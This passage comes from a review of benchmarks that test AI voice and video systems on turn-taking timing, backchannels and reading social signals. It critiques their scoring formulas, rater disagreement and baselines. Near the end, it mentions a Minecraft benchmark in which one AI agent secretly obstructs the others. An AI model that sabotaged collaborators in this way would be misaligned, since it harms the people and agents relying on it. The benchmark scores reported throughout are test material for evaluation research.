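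| Abandoning a sentence | 9.6% | Mean 2.75 s | 50% |
| Asking a rhetorical question | 9.2% | Median 2.6 s | 85% |

TACT scores a system's timing by comparing it with the curve for the speaker's intent:

penalty = ∫ w(t) × (H(t) − S(t))² dt

timing score = 1 − penalty ÷ ∫ w(t) dt

Here t runs from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it. H(t) is the share of people who would have started speaking by time t. S(t) is 0 until the system starts speaking and 1 from then on. The weight w(t) is largest at the times when people most often reply to that kind of turn. The formula squares the difference between S(t) and H(t) at each moment, weights the result by w(t), and adds up the weighted values. Statisticians call this penalty a threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. If annotators disagree about the intent, H(t) is a blend of several curves.

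The situation one second after the end of a turn shows how this works. In the test episodes, people had replied by then to 78% of the direct questions and 12% of the reflective ones. Using these shares for H(t), the squared differences are:

| | System has already replied | System is still silent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | (0.78 − 1)² = 0.05 | (0.78 − 0)² = 0.61 |
| Reflective question | (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77 | (0.12 − 0)² = 0.01 |

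TACT penalizes a fast reply heavily after a reflective question but very little after a direct one. The full score also covers how long the system speaks and whether it talks over people at bad moments.

The best of eleven systems on TACT, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. Most systems replied quickly whatever the speaker wanted. Moshi, an open full-duplex model, started speaking within a second in at least 95% of direct, reflective and rhetorical cases alike. It ranked tenth on TACT but second when Shamsaie and Modarressi scored the systems by the rules of Full-Duplex-Bench.

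The systems were also bad at joining in early. When a speaker invited a backchannel, people started theirs before the speaker had finished in 63% of cases, while no system did so in more than 14%. The systems' contributions at these points lasted a median of 8.4 seconds, compared with 1.1 for people, so the systems were taking the turn rather than backchanneling. *Talking Turns*, which used a judge model trained on human conversations, also found that systems can interrupt too aggressively and rarely backchannel.

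To check the scores, five people rated 1,280 episodes. Across 88 combinations of system and condition, their ratings correlated at .81 with TACT and at .46 with the Full-Duplex-Bench rules. A version of those rules that took intent into account reached .62. Knowing the intent therefore seems to explain a little under half of the improvement, and scoring exact times the rest. Correlations between averages like these are usually higher than those for single replies, so .81 doesn't mean that TACT can reliably judge one reply.

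### How far to trust the TACT scores

The intent labels are a weak point because a language model's output makes up 30% of each one, although the annotators agreed fairly well (0.73 after correcting for chance). Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge that this model may share the faults of the systems under test, and they provide a version based only on the annotators' judgments.

A more serious problem is that the annotators saw how the conversation continued before they labelled it. If they saw the listener wait two seconds, they may have called the question reflective for that reason. The curve for reflective questions would then show long waits partly because annotators had used long waits to identify them. This would also favour people over systems, since the labels would partly depend on what the person in the recording did. Labelling episodes that stop at the end of the turn would solve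 this.

The curves don't quite match what people did in the test either. The curve for direct questions implies that about 92% of people reply within a second, but only 78% did. For rhetorical questions, annotators found silence acceptable in 85% of cases, and TACT uses that figure as the probability that nobody replies. But people can find silence acceptable and still choose to reply, and they stayed silent 74% of the time.

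The score also doesn't reward behaving exactly like people. Suppose that 90% of people have replied by a certain moment. Those who have replied get a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and those who haven't get 0.9² = 0.81, so the average penalty for people is:

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.81) = 0.09

A system that has always replied by then gets only 0.01. The same is true at other moments, so a system that recognised the intent and always chose the middle of the human range would get a better timing score than people do, which means the human score of 0.86 is not a ceiling. Shamsaie and Modarressi's proof that copying the human distribution is the best strategy applies to the reverse arrangement, in which a system's whole range of reply times is scored against one person's reply.

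A system that never speaks scores 0.14 on TACT's interruption episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the published formulas. Overlap counts most in those episodes, and a silent system should get full marks for it because it can't talk over anyone.

For these reasons, the simple percentages are better evidence than the gap between 0.47 and 0.86. People reply to reflective questions within a second 12% of the time, so a system that does so nearly every time is clearly not adjusting to the question. This conclusion depends on the labels but not on the scoring formula.

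### SocialOmni and the half-second rule

*SocialOmni* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision to speak without measuring reaction time. It stopped 200 video clips of conversations at a chosen moment and asked models whether a particular person should start speaking then. The right answer was "yes" for 128 clips, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 64.0%. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the audio had been quiet for half a second scored 63.5%.

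Only two of the eleven systems, VITA-1.5 (65.5%) and OmniVinci (64.5%), beat the 64% that always saying "yes" would score. With 200 clips, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so neither was clearly better than that baseline.

Five of the systems received no audio. The four Gemini models got only still frames, because the connection Xie and colleagues used did not pass on audio. GPT-4o got frames and a machine transcript. These five scored between 49.5% and 55.5%, which might seem to show how much a model needs audio.

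But accuracy hides the same kind of bias as on FriendBench. The table separates the clips in which the person should have spoken from those in which they should not, and adds d′, the measure of how well a judge tells two groups apart, calculated from these rates:

| | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 64.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Half-second pause rule | 63.5% | 85.2% | 75.0% | 0.37 |
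| VITA-1.5 | 65.5% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 0.51 |
| OmniVinci | 64.5% | 70.3% | 45.8% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no sound | 52.0% | 32.0% | 12.5% | 0.68 |

Gemini 3 Pro had one of the lower accuracies because it rarely answered "yes" on a test where "yes" was usually right, but it distinguished the two kinds of clip about as well as the most accurate systems did. With only 72 "no" clips, the differences in d′ between the three models could easily be chance. VITA-1.5 scored 66.0% when Xie and colleagues removed the sound, so its lead doesn't show that it uses pauses or falling pitch.

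A system could also be good at replying but poor at judging when to speak. When made to reply at all 128 suitable moments, GPT-4o wrote the best replies of any system, but it spoke at only 30% of those moments when it chose when to speak. VITA-1.5 spoke at 88% and got the highest combined score for speaking and replying well. That score came from three language models acting as judges, which gave a sample of VITA-1.5's replies 42 out of 100, while people gave the same replies 11.

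All eleven systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the leading models can do now. In a future test, a system would still need to beat the half-second rule before anyone could call its results social understanding.

### What counts as a backchannel

Part of the difficulty in comparing these tests is that they define the same events differently:

| | Definition of a backchannel |
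|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench | Shorter than 1 second and fewer than two words |
| M3-DuplexBench | No longer than 0.8 seconds |
| TURNBENCH | Any length, if the listener isn't trying to take the turn |

*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando et al., 2026) compares systems in English and Japanese, and *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria et al., 2026) covers six types of conversation, from arguments to storytelling. Suppose a listener takes 1.2 seconds to say "Oh no, that's terrible" while a friend describes a burglary. This is a turn under the first two definitions and a backchannel under the third. If the listener says "Wait!" in 0.4 seconds, it is a backchannel under the first two definitions, even though the listener wants the speaker to stop.

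Jiang and colleagues had three annotators label 30 hours of conversation between voice actors, using definitions from the study of human conversation. This avoids the odd results of relying on timing alone, but the annotators have to judge what the listener meant. Most of their disagreements were about whether someone talking over the speaker had taken the turn. The benchmark drops events without a majority label, so it leaves out many of the cases in which the choice of definition matters most.

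The recordings also show that the human standard depends on which changes of speaker are counted. Listeners began their turns a median of 281 milliseconds before the speaker had finished, or 151 milliseconds if interruptions are excluded. Counting only changes of speaker without overlap gives a median gap of 380 milliseconds. A developer could choose any of these as the human reaction time to match.

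Even with perfect definitions, a system can't always react both quickly and correctly. "Yeah" may be a backchannel or the start of "Yeah, but you said the opposite yesterday", and nobody can tell which from the first sound. One of OpenAI's settings for detecting speech caught 99% of interruptions, with a median delay of 0.18 seconds, but also reacted to 46% of backchannels and noises. A program that predicts who will speak next caught 94.5% of interruptions and reacted to only 10.7% of backchannels and noises, but it took about a second. A benchmark that rewards stopping quickly favours the OpenAI setting, even though it often stops speaking when it shouldn't.

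### Scoring timing by how usual it is

Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *TurnNat*, avoid these categories altogether. They trained a model on 250 hours of natural conversation to predict who will be speaking over the next two seconds. It divides those seconds into four periods and gives a probability to every combination of speech and silence for the two people, of which there are 2⁸ = 256. The score depends on how surprising the actual pattern was:

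surprise = −log(probability of what happened)

A pattern with a 50% probability has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a 1% probability has a surprise of 4.6. TurnNat averages the surprise around the points where people start or stop speaking and gives extra weight to the most surprising quarter.

To test TurnNat, Zhang and colleagues altered 1,000 clips, for instance by delaying a reply by 1.2 to 2 seconds or adding backchannels. TurnNat gave the original a better score than the altered version in 88.0% of pairs, but people who listened to 150 of the pairs chose the original as more natural in 70.0% of their judgements. TurnNat may therefore be detecting changes that many people don't notice or mind. The 88% figure measures how well it detects editing more than how well it predicts what listeners prefer.

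It also did much worse when comparing clips from different conversations. A randomly chosen original scored higher than a randomly chosen altered clip only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters because developers will want to compare systems that talk freely with users, and those systems will produce different conversations.

Good timing is sometimes unusual. A friend who hears about a death may wait four seconds before replying, which is rare in ordinary conversation. TurnNat uses only who is speaking when, so it could score this silence as poorly as one caused by a system freezing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss cases that depend on the words, the speaker's intent or the relationship. TACT's labels are meant to supply this information, which TurnNat leaves out so that it doesn't need labels.

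Fukuda and colleagues compare the timing of each reply with that of a person's reply at the same point in the conversation. In English chat, the fastest system replied after an average of 0.58 seconds, but a system that took 1.67 seconds was at least as close to the human timing. Both were off by more than 1.4 seconds on average. Some of this error is unavoidable, since a second person in the same conversation would also have replied at a different time.

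### Separating social skill from engineering

A slow reply may come from a poor sense of timing, a long computation or a bad connection. When Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Live, its median delay after the end of a turn was 1.23 seconds, including the time to produce the reply and send it over the network. Users experience the whole delay, so this is the right figure for choosing a product, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model detected that the speaker had finished.

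When a system speaks can depend as much on its settings as on its model. OpenAI's voice service lets developers choose how it detects the end of a turn. The setting that relies on silence alone detected 96% of turn endings but also reacted to 53% of the pauses within turns. The setting that also considers whether the sentence sounds complete detected 30% of endings and reacted to 2% of pauses. The same service can therefore seem pushy or hesitant depending on which setting is used.

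A slow system can appear tactful because its delay gives users time to continue. On TACT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had a median delay of 0.31 seconds with minimal reasoning and 0.74 seconds with high reasoning. With high reasoning, it did better when users paused (0.52 against 0.45) and worse when they had finished (0.48 against 0.52). One would expect the same pattern from adding a fixed delay to every reply, without any improvement in judging when to wait.

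Engineering may also explain why the systems didn't adapt to individual speakers. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system a description of the speaker's habits, such as how long they tend to pause, then replaced it with a description of someone with opposite habits. The systems' timing hardly changed, although people's timing differed considerably between such speakers. But if a separate component determines when the user has finished, the language model may interpret the description correctly but have no way to act on it.

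Researchers could reduce the effect of fixed delays by measuring how much a system's timing changes between situations. People take about 1.5 seconds longer to answer reflective questions than direct ones. If a system answers a direct question after 0.3 seconds and a reflective one after 1.8, a slow connection might add 0.6 seconds to both, but the difference would still be 1.5 seconds. A system that took 0.9 seconds to answer each would have a difference of zero. Measuring the difference would not be enough for models that reason before speaking, because reflective questions may take them longer to answer. Researchers would also need to record when the reply was ready, to see whether the system had delayed a finished reply or was still producing it.

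## Social Signal Bench and the scoring of disagreement between raters

People who label conversations often disagree. Most benchmarks take the majority label or, like TURNBENCH, drop events that have no majority. *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements and bases its scoring formula on them.

### The clips and the raters

The benchmark has 47 hours of English conversation, 25 on video and 22 as sound only, in clips of 5 to 20 seconds. The clips come from online videos, sales calls and long video-conference conversations between two people. For each video clip, a model lists which of ten signals the speaker shows: agreement, confidence, interest, frustration, uncertainty, hesitation, stress, confusion, skepticism and disagreement. Several can occur together, and many clips have none. The audio clips use only the first six, because raters found too few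 clear examples of the other four in the audio.

People labelled about 28 of the 47 hours. A model labelled the rest, which serve only as training data. At least three trained raters independently labelled each clip in the 28 hours. The raters were behavioural and social science students on six-month internships who first practised on calibration videos. A rater who saw clear evidence of a signal marked when it began and ended, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. If the behaviour fell between two signals, the rater could mark both with low confidence. The instructions said that a false mark was worse than a missed signal.

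### Kappa and the raters' agreement

Two raters can agree a lot by chance, especially about a rare signal, since both leave most clips unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark interest in 20 of 100 clips, and 8 of those clips are the same. They both leave 68 clips unmarked, so they agree on 76 of the 100. Two people who each marked 20 clips at random would agree on about 68:

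chance agreement = (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.68

kappa = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

On Social Signal Bench, kappa was lowest for interest (0.19), skepticism (0.23), stress (0.25) and uncertainty (0.33). There is no generally accepted threshold for an acceptable kappa, but these values are low by any of the usual guidelines.

Some of this disagreement is about timing, because Ravi and colleagues calculated kappa second by second. If two raters notice the same four-second hesitation in a one-minute video, but one marks it two seconds later than the other, their kappa is 0.46. If the marks are three seconds apart, it falls to 0.20. Ravi and colleagues found that the disagreement remaining on video after review was more about when a signal began and ended than about whether it occurred, so agreement about whole clips is probably better than the published values suggest.

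Low agreement is also normal for labels of this kind. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four people relabel samples from four well-known dialogue collections and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. Average kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, and agreement was strong in only 35% of cases. The lowest and highest values both came from lines in *Friends*. For the set with higher agreement, raters had more than the text to go on and used standard emotion labels, while the labels for the other set included "peaceful" and "powerful". Kappa therefore depends on the labels and the channels available to raters, as well as on the raters themselves.

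### Whether disagreement is noise

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes one camp that tries to resolve disagreement between raters, by voting or by discarding disputed items, and another that keeps it, arguing that more than one label can be right.

The best argument for resolving disagreement between raters is that people make mistakes they would admit to. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), pairs of people who evaluated the work of AI systems disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their judgements. When they discussed these cases, some accepted that the evidence showed they were wrong. A majority vote of their first answers differed from the consensus they reached on only 6% of judgements.

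The same person's ratings also vary over time. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), ratings from different people correlated at about 0.67, while one person's ratings correlated at 0.79 with their own repeat ratings five months later. Very roughly, inconsistency within one person accounts for 0.21 of the 0.33 gap between the correlation across people and a perfect correlation, and lasting differences between people account for the other 0.12. If the inconsistencies are independent, averaging several raters removes most of them.

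The reason to keep disagreement is that some behaviour supports two readings. Plank gives the example of someone who is asked whether everything is ok and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." One person could reasonably take this as a yes and another as a no. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, describe a speaker who says it is a nice day and asks, with an exaggerated smile, "Why are we arguing?" Annotators heard anger or frustration. Choosing one reading by vote would simplify the label without making it more accurate.

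Averaging can even produce a judgement that no rater made. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), one expert gave chatbot responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 for how they handled boundaries, while another averaged 2.1 and gave 92% of the responses a 2. The average of the two is about 3, a score the second expert almost never gave. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise found, in its case study, that disagreement mostly reflected individual raters' stable habits rather than random slips.

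Both arguments are partly right, but the first depends on having something to check. A person can show a colleague that a file is missing, but has nothing comparable to show that a speaker was skeptical. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. Annotators explain each label and later judge whether the labels and explanations are valid. If annotators reject their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake.

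Ravi and colleagues mostly keep the disagreement between raters. An expert reviewed a mark only when no other rater had marked the same signal or a related one, and left about 90% of the video annotations unchanged.

### How the evidence weights work

Each signal in the answer key gets a weight between 0 and 1. For any moment in a recording, the formula is:

s = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Here n is the number of trained raters who marked the signal, and a is their average confidence, with low counting as 0.33, medium as 0.66 and high as 1. If a were the chance that each rater was right, and their errors were independent, s would be the chance that at least one of them was right. Ravi and colleagues call s a heuristic and don't claim it is a real probability. The weight for a clip, p, is the average of s over the parts of the clip where someone marked the signal.

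The table compares these weights with the simplest alternative, the share of raters who marked the signal:

| Marks from three raters | Evidence weight | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|
| One high, two none | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| One high, one low, one none | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Three medium | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Three low | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| One low, two none | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If one rater is sure that "Great, thanks for that" shows frustration and two others mark nothing, the signal gets full weight, more than if all three had marked it with medium confidence. As Ravi and colleagues acknowledge, the weight is based only on evidence in favour and leaves out the raters who marked nothing. This is partly justified because the instructions told raters to leave doubtful cases unmarked, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that the signal was absent. Using confidence also makes sense, since people in *Emotion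 Ratings* (2021) disagreed more about the items they felt less sure of.

The second row is harder to defend. When another rater supports the first one with low confidence, the weight falls from 1 to 0.89, because the formula averages the two confidences before combining them. Multiplying the raters' separate doubts would avoid this:

1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0.33) = 1

### Evidence-Weighted F1

Ordinary F1 treats every wrong label as equally wrong. To give credit for near misses, Ravi and colleagues sorted the signals into clusters. Uncertainty, hesitation and confusion form one cluster, and skepticism and disagreement form another. A prediction earns a credit of 1 for the right signal, 0.66 for another signal in the same cluster, 0.33 for one in a neighbouring cluster and 0 for anything else. The score is:

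EW-F1 = 2S ÷ (N′ + W)

W is the total weight of the signals in the answer key. The scoring program pairs each prediction with at most one of those signals. S is the sum of weight times credit over all pairs. N′ is the sum of the paired signals' weights, plus 1 for every unpaired prediction. Missing a doubtful signal therefore lowers a model's score less than missing a clear one, but every unpaired prediction carries the full penalty.

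In Ravi and colleagues' example, the answer key for a clip is uncertainty, with a weight of 0.9, and hesitation, with a weight of 0.6. W is therefore 1.5. A model that names only hesitation has S = 0.6 and N′ = 0.6:

(2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 + 1.5) = 0.571

If it also names confusion, the program pairs that with uncertainty. S is then (0.9 × 0.66) + 0.6 = 1.194, and N′ is 1.5:

(2 × 1.194) ÷ (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.796

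| The model's answer | EW-F1 | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and hesitation | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Confusion and hesitation | 0.796 | 0.500 |
| Hesitation | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| Boredom and hesitation | 0.387 | 0.500 |

Ordinary F1 scores a model that leaves out "uncertainty" above one that answers "confusion" instead, because the metric counts "confusion" as both a miss and a false alarm. EW-F1 reverses that order, which seems fairer. The last row shows a limit of any fixed list of signals. If the speaker really was bored, the model loses points for saying so, because boredom is not one of the ten.

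Ravi and colleagues tested the formula by damaging a perfect set of answers. Replacing half of the eligible labels with others from the same cluster lowered the score to 0.90, while replacing them with unrelated labels lowered it to 0.67. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but not that the credits are right, because the same clusters defined both the damage and the credit. The team set the credits by hand and has not yet compared them with people's opinions of which mistakes are serious. Those opinions may also depend on the application. Labeling a customer as disagreeing when they are only skeptical receives a credit of 0.66, but a salesperson who acted on that label might give up on a sale.

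The choice of credits and weights made little difference to the rankings. Using other plausible credits, or giving every signal a weight of 1, reordered only four models that were within half a point of each other. Switching to an ordinary F1 that counts every signal equally had a larger effect, dropping the top model to third.

Seven of the benchmark's eight authors work at Interhuman AI, a Danish startup that had raised €2 million by August 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Interhuman AI raises €2M to build the social intelligence layer for AI* (2025). In *The model that reads what words can't say*, the company advertises a model that detects 12 social signals, which match the benchmark's ten plus engagement and disengagement. The team chose the benchmark's signals because they are useful for feedback on conversations, at first in sales training. A company that sells such a detector has an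 interest in which signals the benchmark includes and which models score poorly. However, the team has promised to release the scoring code, and it reports several results that make its own benchmark look worse.

### What the models and the raters scored

All the models got the same instructions, about 1,400 words long, with definitions and 70 examples of cues. The best frontier model on video was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, with an EW-F1 of 40.9 out of 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 40.6, Gemini 4 Argon 40.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol 39.6. Muse Spark received a transcript instead of the soundtrack. Its lead over the models that received audio is far too small to matter, but the result suggests that those models gained little from tone of voice.

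Ravi and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on their labels, which raised its score from 20.6 to 44.0. The trained model's score fell to 22.1 with the sound muted and to 15.4 with a black screen. The model clearly depends on both sound and video, but these drops exaggerate how much each contributes. It had never trained on black frames, and it reported no signal on 92% of the black-screen clips.

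Five trained raters took the test on 313 of the video clips, seeing only what a model sees. They averaged 38.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35 to 43. The best models score slightly higher, but this may not mean that they read people better than trained humans do.

A much less flattering comparison is with a constant answer, one that lists the same signals for every clip without watching any of them. It scored 39.1 on the same 313 clips. Ravi and colleagues picked this answer after looking at the answer key, which helps it somewhat. Even so, a score of 39 on these clips is not evidence of perception. Raters who heard only the sound of 391 clips scored 40.6, against 36.2 for the best constant answer, but that difference could be chance.

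The models answered all 2,372 test clips, and the answer key marks no signal in 47% of them, compared with 26% of the clips the raters saw. A constant answer is wrong on every such clip, so it would probably score below 39.1 on the full set, and the models may beat it by more than they appear to. The raters might also beat it by more on a set with that many empty clips, if they were better at leaving those clips blank. They wrongly marked a signal on 53% of the empty clips they saw.

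### Why the comparison does not show superhuman perception

Beyond the different clips, the answer key itself puts a single person at a disadvantage, because it pools the marks of several raters. Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 moments that could reasonably count as signals, and every rater notices a random half of them. Three raters will mark about 88 between them. A fourth, equally good rater marks 50, of which about 44 are in the answer key. That rater's ordinary F1 is:

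(2 × 44) ÷ (50 + 88) = 0.64

This person has made no false observation and is exactly as perceptive as the people who wrote the key. A model that marked all 100 moments would score 0.94. It would be good at predicting what somebody in a group might notice, which can be useful, but no individual was trying to do that. Training on pooled labels directly teaches a model to predict what somebody in the group might notice.

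The original raters also watched whole videos, from about half a minute to three minutes long, while the models and the five test raters saw clips of at most 20 seconds. A pause before a sentence may be the speaker's habit rather than a sign of hesitation, and a viewer needs to hear more than one sentence to tell. Some of the labels may therefore be impossible for a person or a model to recover from the clip alone.

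The labels also record what observers perceived rather than what the speaker felt, so a model will lose points if it recognises that a customer is only showing interest to be polite. FriendBench used records in place of raters' opinions, but few of the ten signals can be checked against facts in this way. Ravi and colleagues say that a high score indicates agreement with human judgements, and they decline to rank the raters against the models.

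A fairer comparison would leave out one of the original raters at a time and score that rater and the model against the others on the same clips. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proposes scoring against one rater at a time and expressing a model's result as the number of raters whose combined judgement it equals. A result of "as good as two raters" would be much easier to interpret than a score of 40.9.

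### Decisions that any such benchmark has to make

Training raters makes them more consistent, partly by teaching them a convention, such as how long a pause counts as hesitation. The 23-point gain from training Qwen2.5-Omni probably comes partly from learning the same convention. Reviewing labels has a similar effect, and on Social Signal Bench one main reviewer made the decisions. Raters also have to be separate people, but in early rounds one person could label both the picture and the sound version of a batch, and the formula counted that person as two raters.

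The review *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition* concludes that culture, age and clinical conditions can change how much observers rely on faces or bodies. Three students from one internship programme may agree because they share a background, and adding more students like them won't reveal what they all miss. Social Signal Bench is entirely in English, while MultiMediate's *Engagement Estimation Leaderboard*, which ranks systems that estimate how engaged people are, includes test sets in other languages and a cross-cultural one. A benchmark that covers several cultures should report separate scores for each group, since an average could hide the differences.

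How much context to show depends on the intended use. If a system will follow a whole meeting, the test should include the earlier conversation. If it will receive only short clips, raters should label those clips without the surrounding conversation. When raters get more context than the models, the score reflects both the models' ability to interpret social signals and their lack of information.

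Clip boundaries can reveal part of the answer. Ravi and colleagues' software cut the recordings so that labels fitted the clips. On average, raters had marked a label during 94% to 98% of the time it covered, compared with 64.5% when the cuts followed sentences. This produces clean labels, but a live system would probably do worse because it isn't given the start and end of a moment of stress. Removing clips without signals has a similar effect. In one of the team's tests, a model's F1, averaged over the signals, was 0.62 on a set balanced in this way and 0.44 on the natural mix.

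A private test set keeps the answers out of models' training data, and Ravi and colleagues were not allowed to redistribute the sales calls and two-person conversations. But outsiders can't check a private set for bad labels or shortcuts, as other researchers did when they found the faults in Social-IQ. This is a bigger concern when the owner also sells a competing product. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a small part of the test set with every rater's marks, and replace that part in the next version. Plank asks for rater-level labels even if they cover only a small part of the data.

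Labels written by models cost little, but they pass on the labelling model's biases to models trained on them. The model that labelled video for the public training set scored 54.8 against human labels on other clips. It found at least one signal in 81% of the clips it labelled, while human raters found one in 63% of theirs. The clips came from different videos, so signals may have been more common in the model's clips, but a model trained on both sets could learn to report signals too often. Having people correct a model's suggestions does not fully solve this problem. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) warns that higher agreement after such help may mean that raters have stopped recording real differences. Ravi and colleagues used only human labels in the test sets.

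The main obstacle to doing all this better is the cost of more raters and more recordings. If the disagreement about interest were mostly noise, the standard formula for averaging raters implies that three raters with a kappa of 0.19 would give a combined label with a reliability of only about 0.41, and that reaching 0.70 would take ten raters. The video test set has 85 recordings, and some signals occur in only about 20 of them. In Ravi and colleagues' simulation, the margin of error for a signal that occurs in 20 recordings is about 13 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 142 such recordings. A fixed budget is best spent on extra raters for signals that people disagree about, like interest, and on extra recordings for signals that are clear but rare.

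## Whether text scores predict conduct in live interaction

A clinic choosing a voice assistant for its waiting room might have written-test scores for ten models. The scores are useful if the models that do better on the test also tend to deal better with patients. Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well a test score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. They usually express it as a correlation between score and outcome, in this case across models.

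A live conversation differs from a written story in three ways. The model has to get its information from voices and faces, it has to act on what it infers instead of answering a question, and it has to deal with a real person. A correlation can weaken at each step. If scores correlate at .8 across the first step, .8 across the second and .7 across the third, and each stage influences only the next, the written and live scores will correlate at only about .45:

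0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45

There are two good reasons to expect text scores to predict conduct in live interaction. First, the same language model does the reasoning in both settings, so being good at working out what people believe should help in both. Second, the empathic accuracy experiments found that words carry much of the content of ordinary conversation. But perception, timing and action can each fail separately, and good reasoning can't make up for a frown the model didn't detect.

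### From described cues to pictures and recordings

*Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentViSS, in which models play the characters in 240 scenes based on the first season of *Friends*. In one scene, Chandler says he is fine but looks low, and Monica should respond supportively. The models get a group picture and portraits that change with the characters' moods. In one condition, the model describes the pictures in words before deciding what to say, and in the other it decides directly from the pictures.

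Three judge models, two of which also took the test, decide whether each character completed its tasks. One task is to adjust to what the others say and show, and another is to achieve a particular result, such as persuading someone. The scores out of 100 were:

| | Adjusting, described first | Adjusting, pictures only | Result, described first | Result, pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8 | 34.1 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
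| Qwen3.5-122B | 61.7 | 30.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.3 | 34.0 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 47.4 | 25.8 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.4 | 40.9 | 72.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 25.6 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 31.3 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Average | 49.6 | 31.2 | 75.2 | 73.6 |

Across the seven models, scores for achieving a result correlate at .91 between the two conditions, but scores for adjusting to others correlate at only .47. Qwen3.5-9B moved from fifth place to first on adjusting when it no longer described the pictures. With so few models, the .47 is very uncertain (95% interval −.44 to .90). Still, the difference makes sense, because characters can achieve most results by talking. Only 85 of the 585 result tasks depended on something visible, such as posture or gaze, and the models averaged 56.5 on those, compared with 77.4 on the rest.

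People also rated the descriptions that four of the models wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.94 out of 3, yet its score for adjusting fell by 38 points when it did not write the description first. It evidently detected the cues but didn't reliably use them, much like the audio-language models that represented a tone of voice but didn't use it. But some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the judges also read each character's private thoughts, and a model that has just described a slumped posture is more likely to mention it there.

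The model has to look at the pictures in both conditions, so neither is a purely written test. Wan and colleagues also ran the scenes without pictures, and the models did worse at adjusting than in either of the other conditions. The pictures therefore contained useful information that the text did not.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, used recordings of real encounters. Their 403 videos show people talking with Jibo, a tabletop robot that has no arms and communicates through speech, gaze and a screen. Annotators marked the moments when the robot did something socially right or wrong, explained why, and suggested what it should have done instead. GPT-4o answered questions about these moments from the transcript alone and from the transcript with 15 still frames:

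| | GPT-4o, transcript | GPT-4o, transcript and frames | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot made a social error | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| What came before | 66% | 64% | 77% |
| What came next | 67% | 66% | 87% |
| Why it was an error | 36% | 39% | 63% |
| What the robot should have done | 38% | 39% | 54% |

In this case, the written score predicts the score with pictures almost perfectly, but only because adding the pictures made almost no difference. A high correlation between a text test and a video test can therefore mean that the models are not using the video. GPT-4o also received no sound. The annotators' most common category was conversational mechanics, which includes interruptions and knowing when to speak. Neither a transcript nor a few still frames would show a half-second pause. All the models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

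### From answering questions to taking part

A language model can predict what someone will do and still fail to act on that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who always plays rock. A person who notices this will play paper. A language model may correctly say that the opponent will play rock, and then play scissors.

In *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), three AI agents work together in the video game Minecraft to make something, such as a boat, and in 15 of the 35 tasks one of them secretly obstructs the others. A model answers some questions from one agent's point of view during the task, such as what materials the agent John has now, and others after watching a video of the whole task, such as what the group was trying to make. Each question has three options. People got 90% of the first kind right and 93% of the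 second, while models that reasoned step by step averaged 50% and 67%.

This doesn't show that taking part is harder than watching, because the two sets of questions are about different things. The inside questions are largely bookkeeping and don't involve tone of voice or facial expression. For example, an agent who uses 4 of 12 planks to make a table has 8 left, but some models answered 12. One common mistake was more social. When an agent announced that it would collect three logs and later reported having two, models often relied on the announcement.

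Five models answered both kinds of question. Their scores on the two kinds correlated at .83 when they answered directly and at .36 when they reasoned step by step. With only five models, one would expect a change of prompt to shift the correlation this much.

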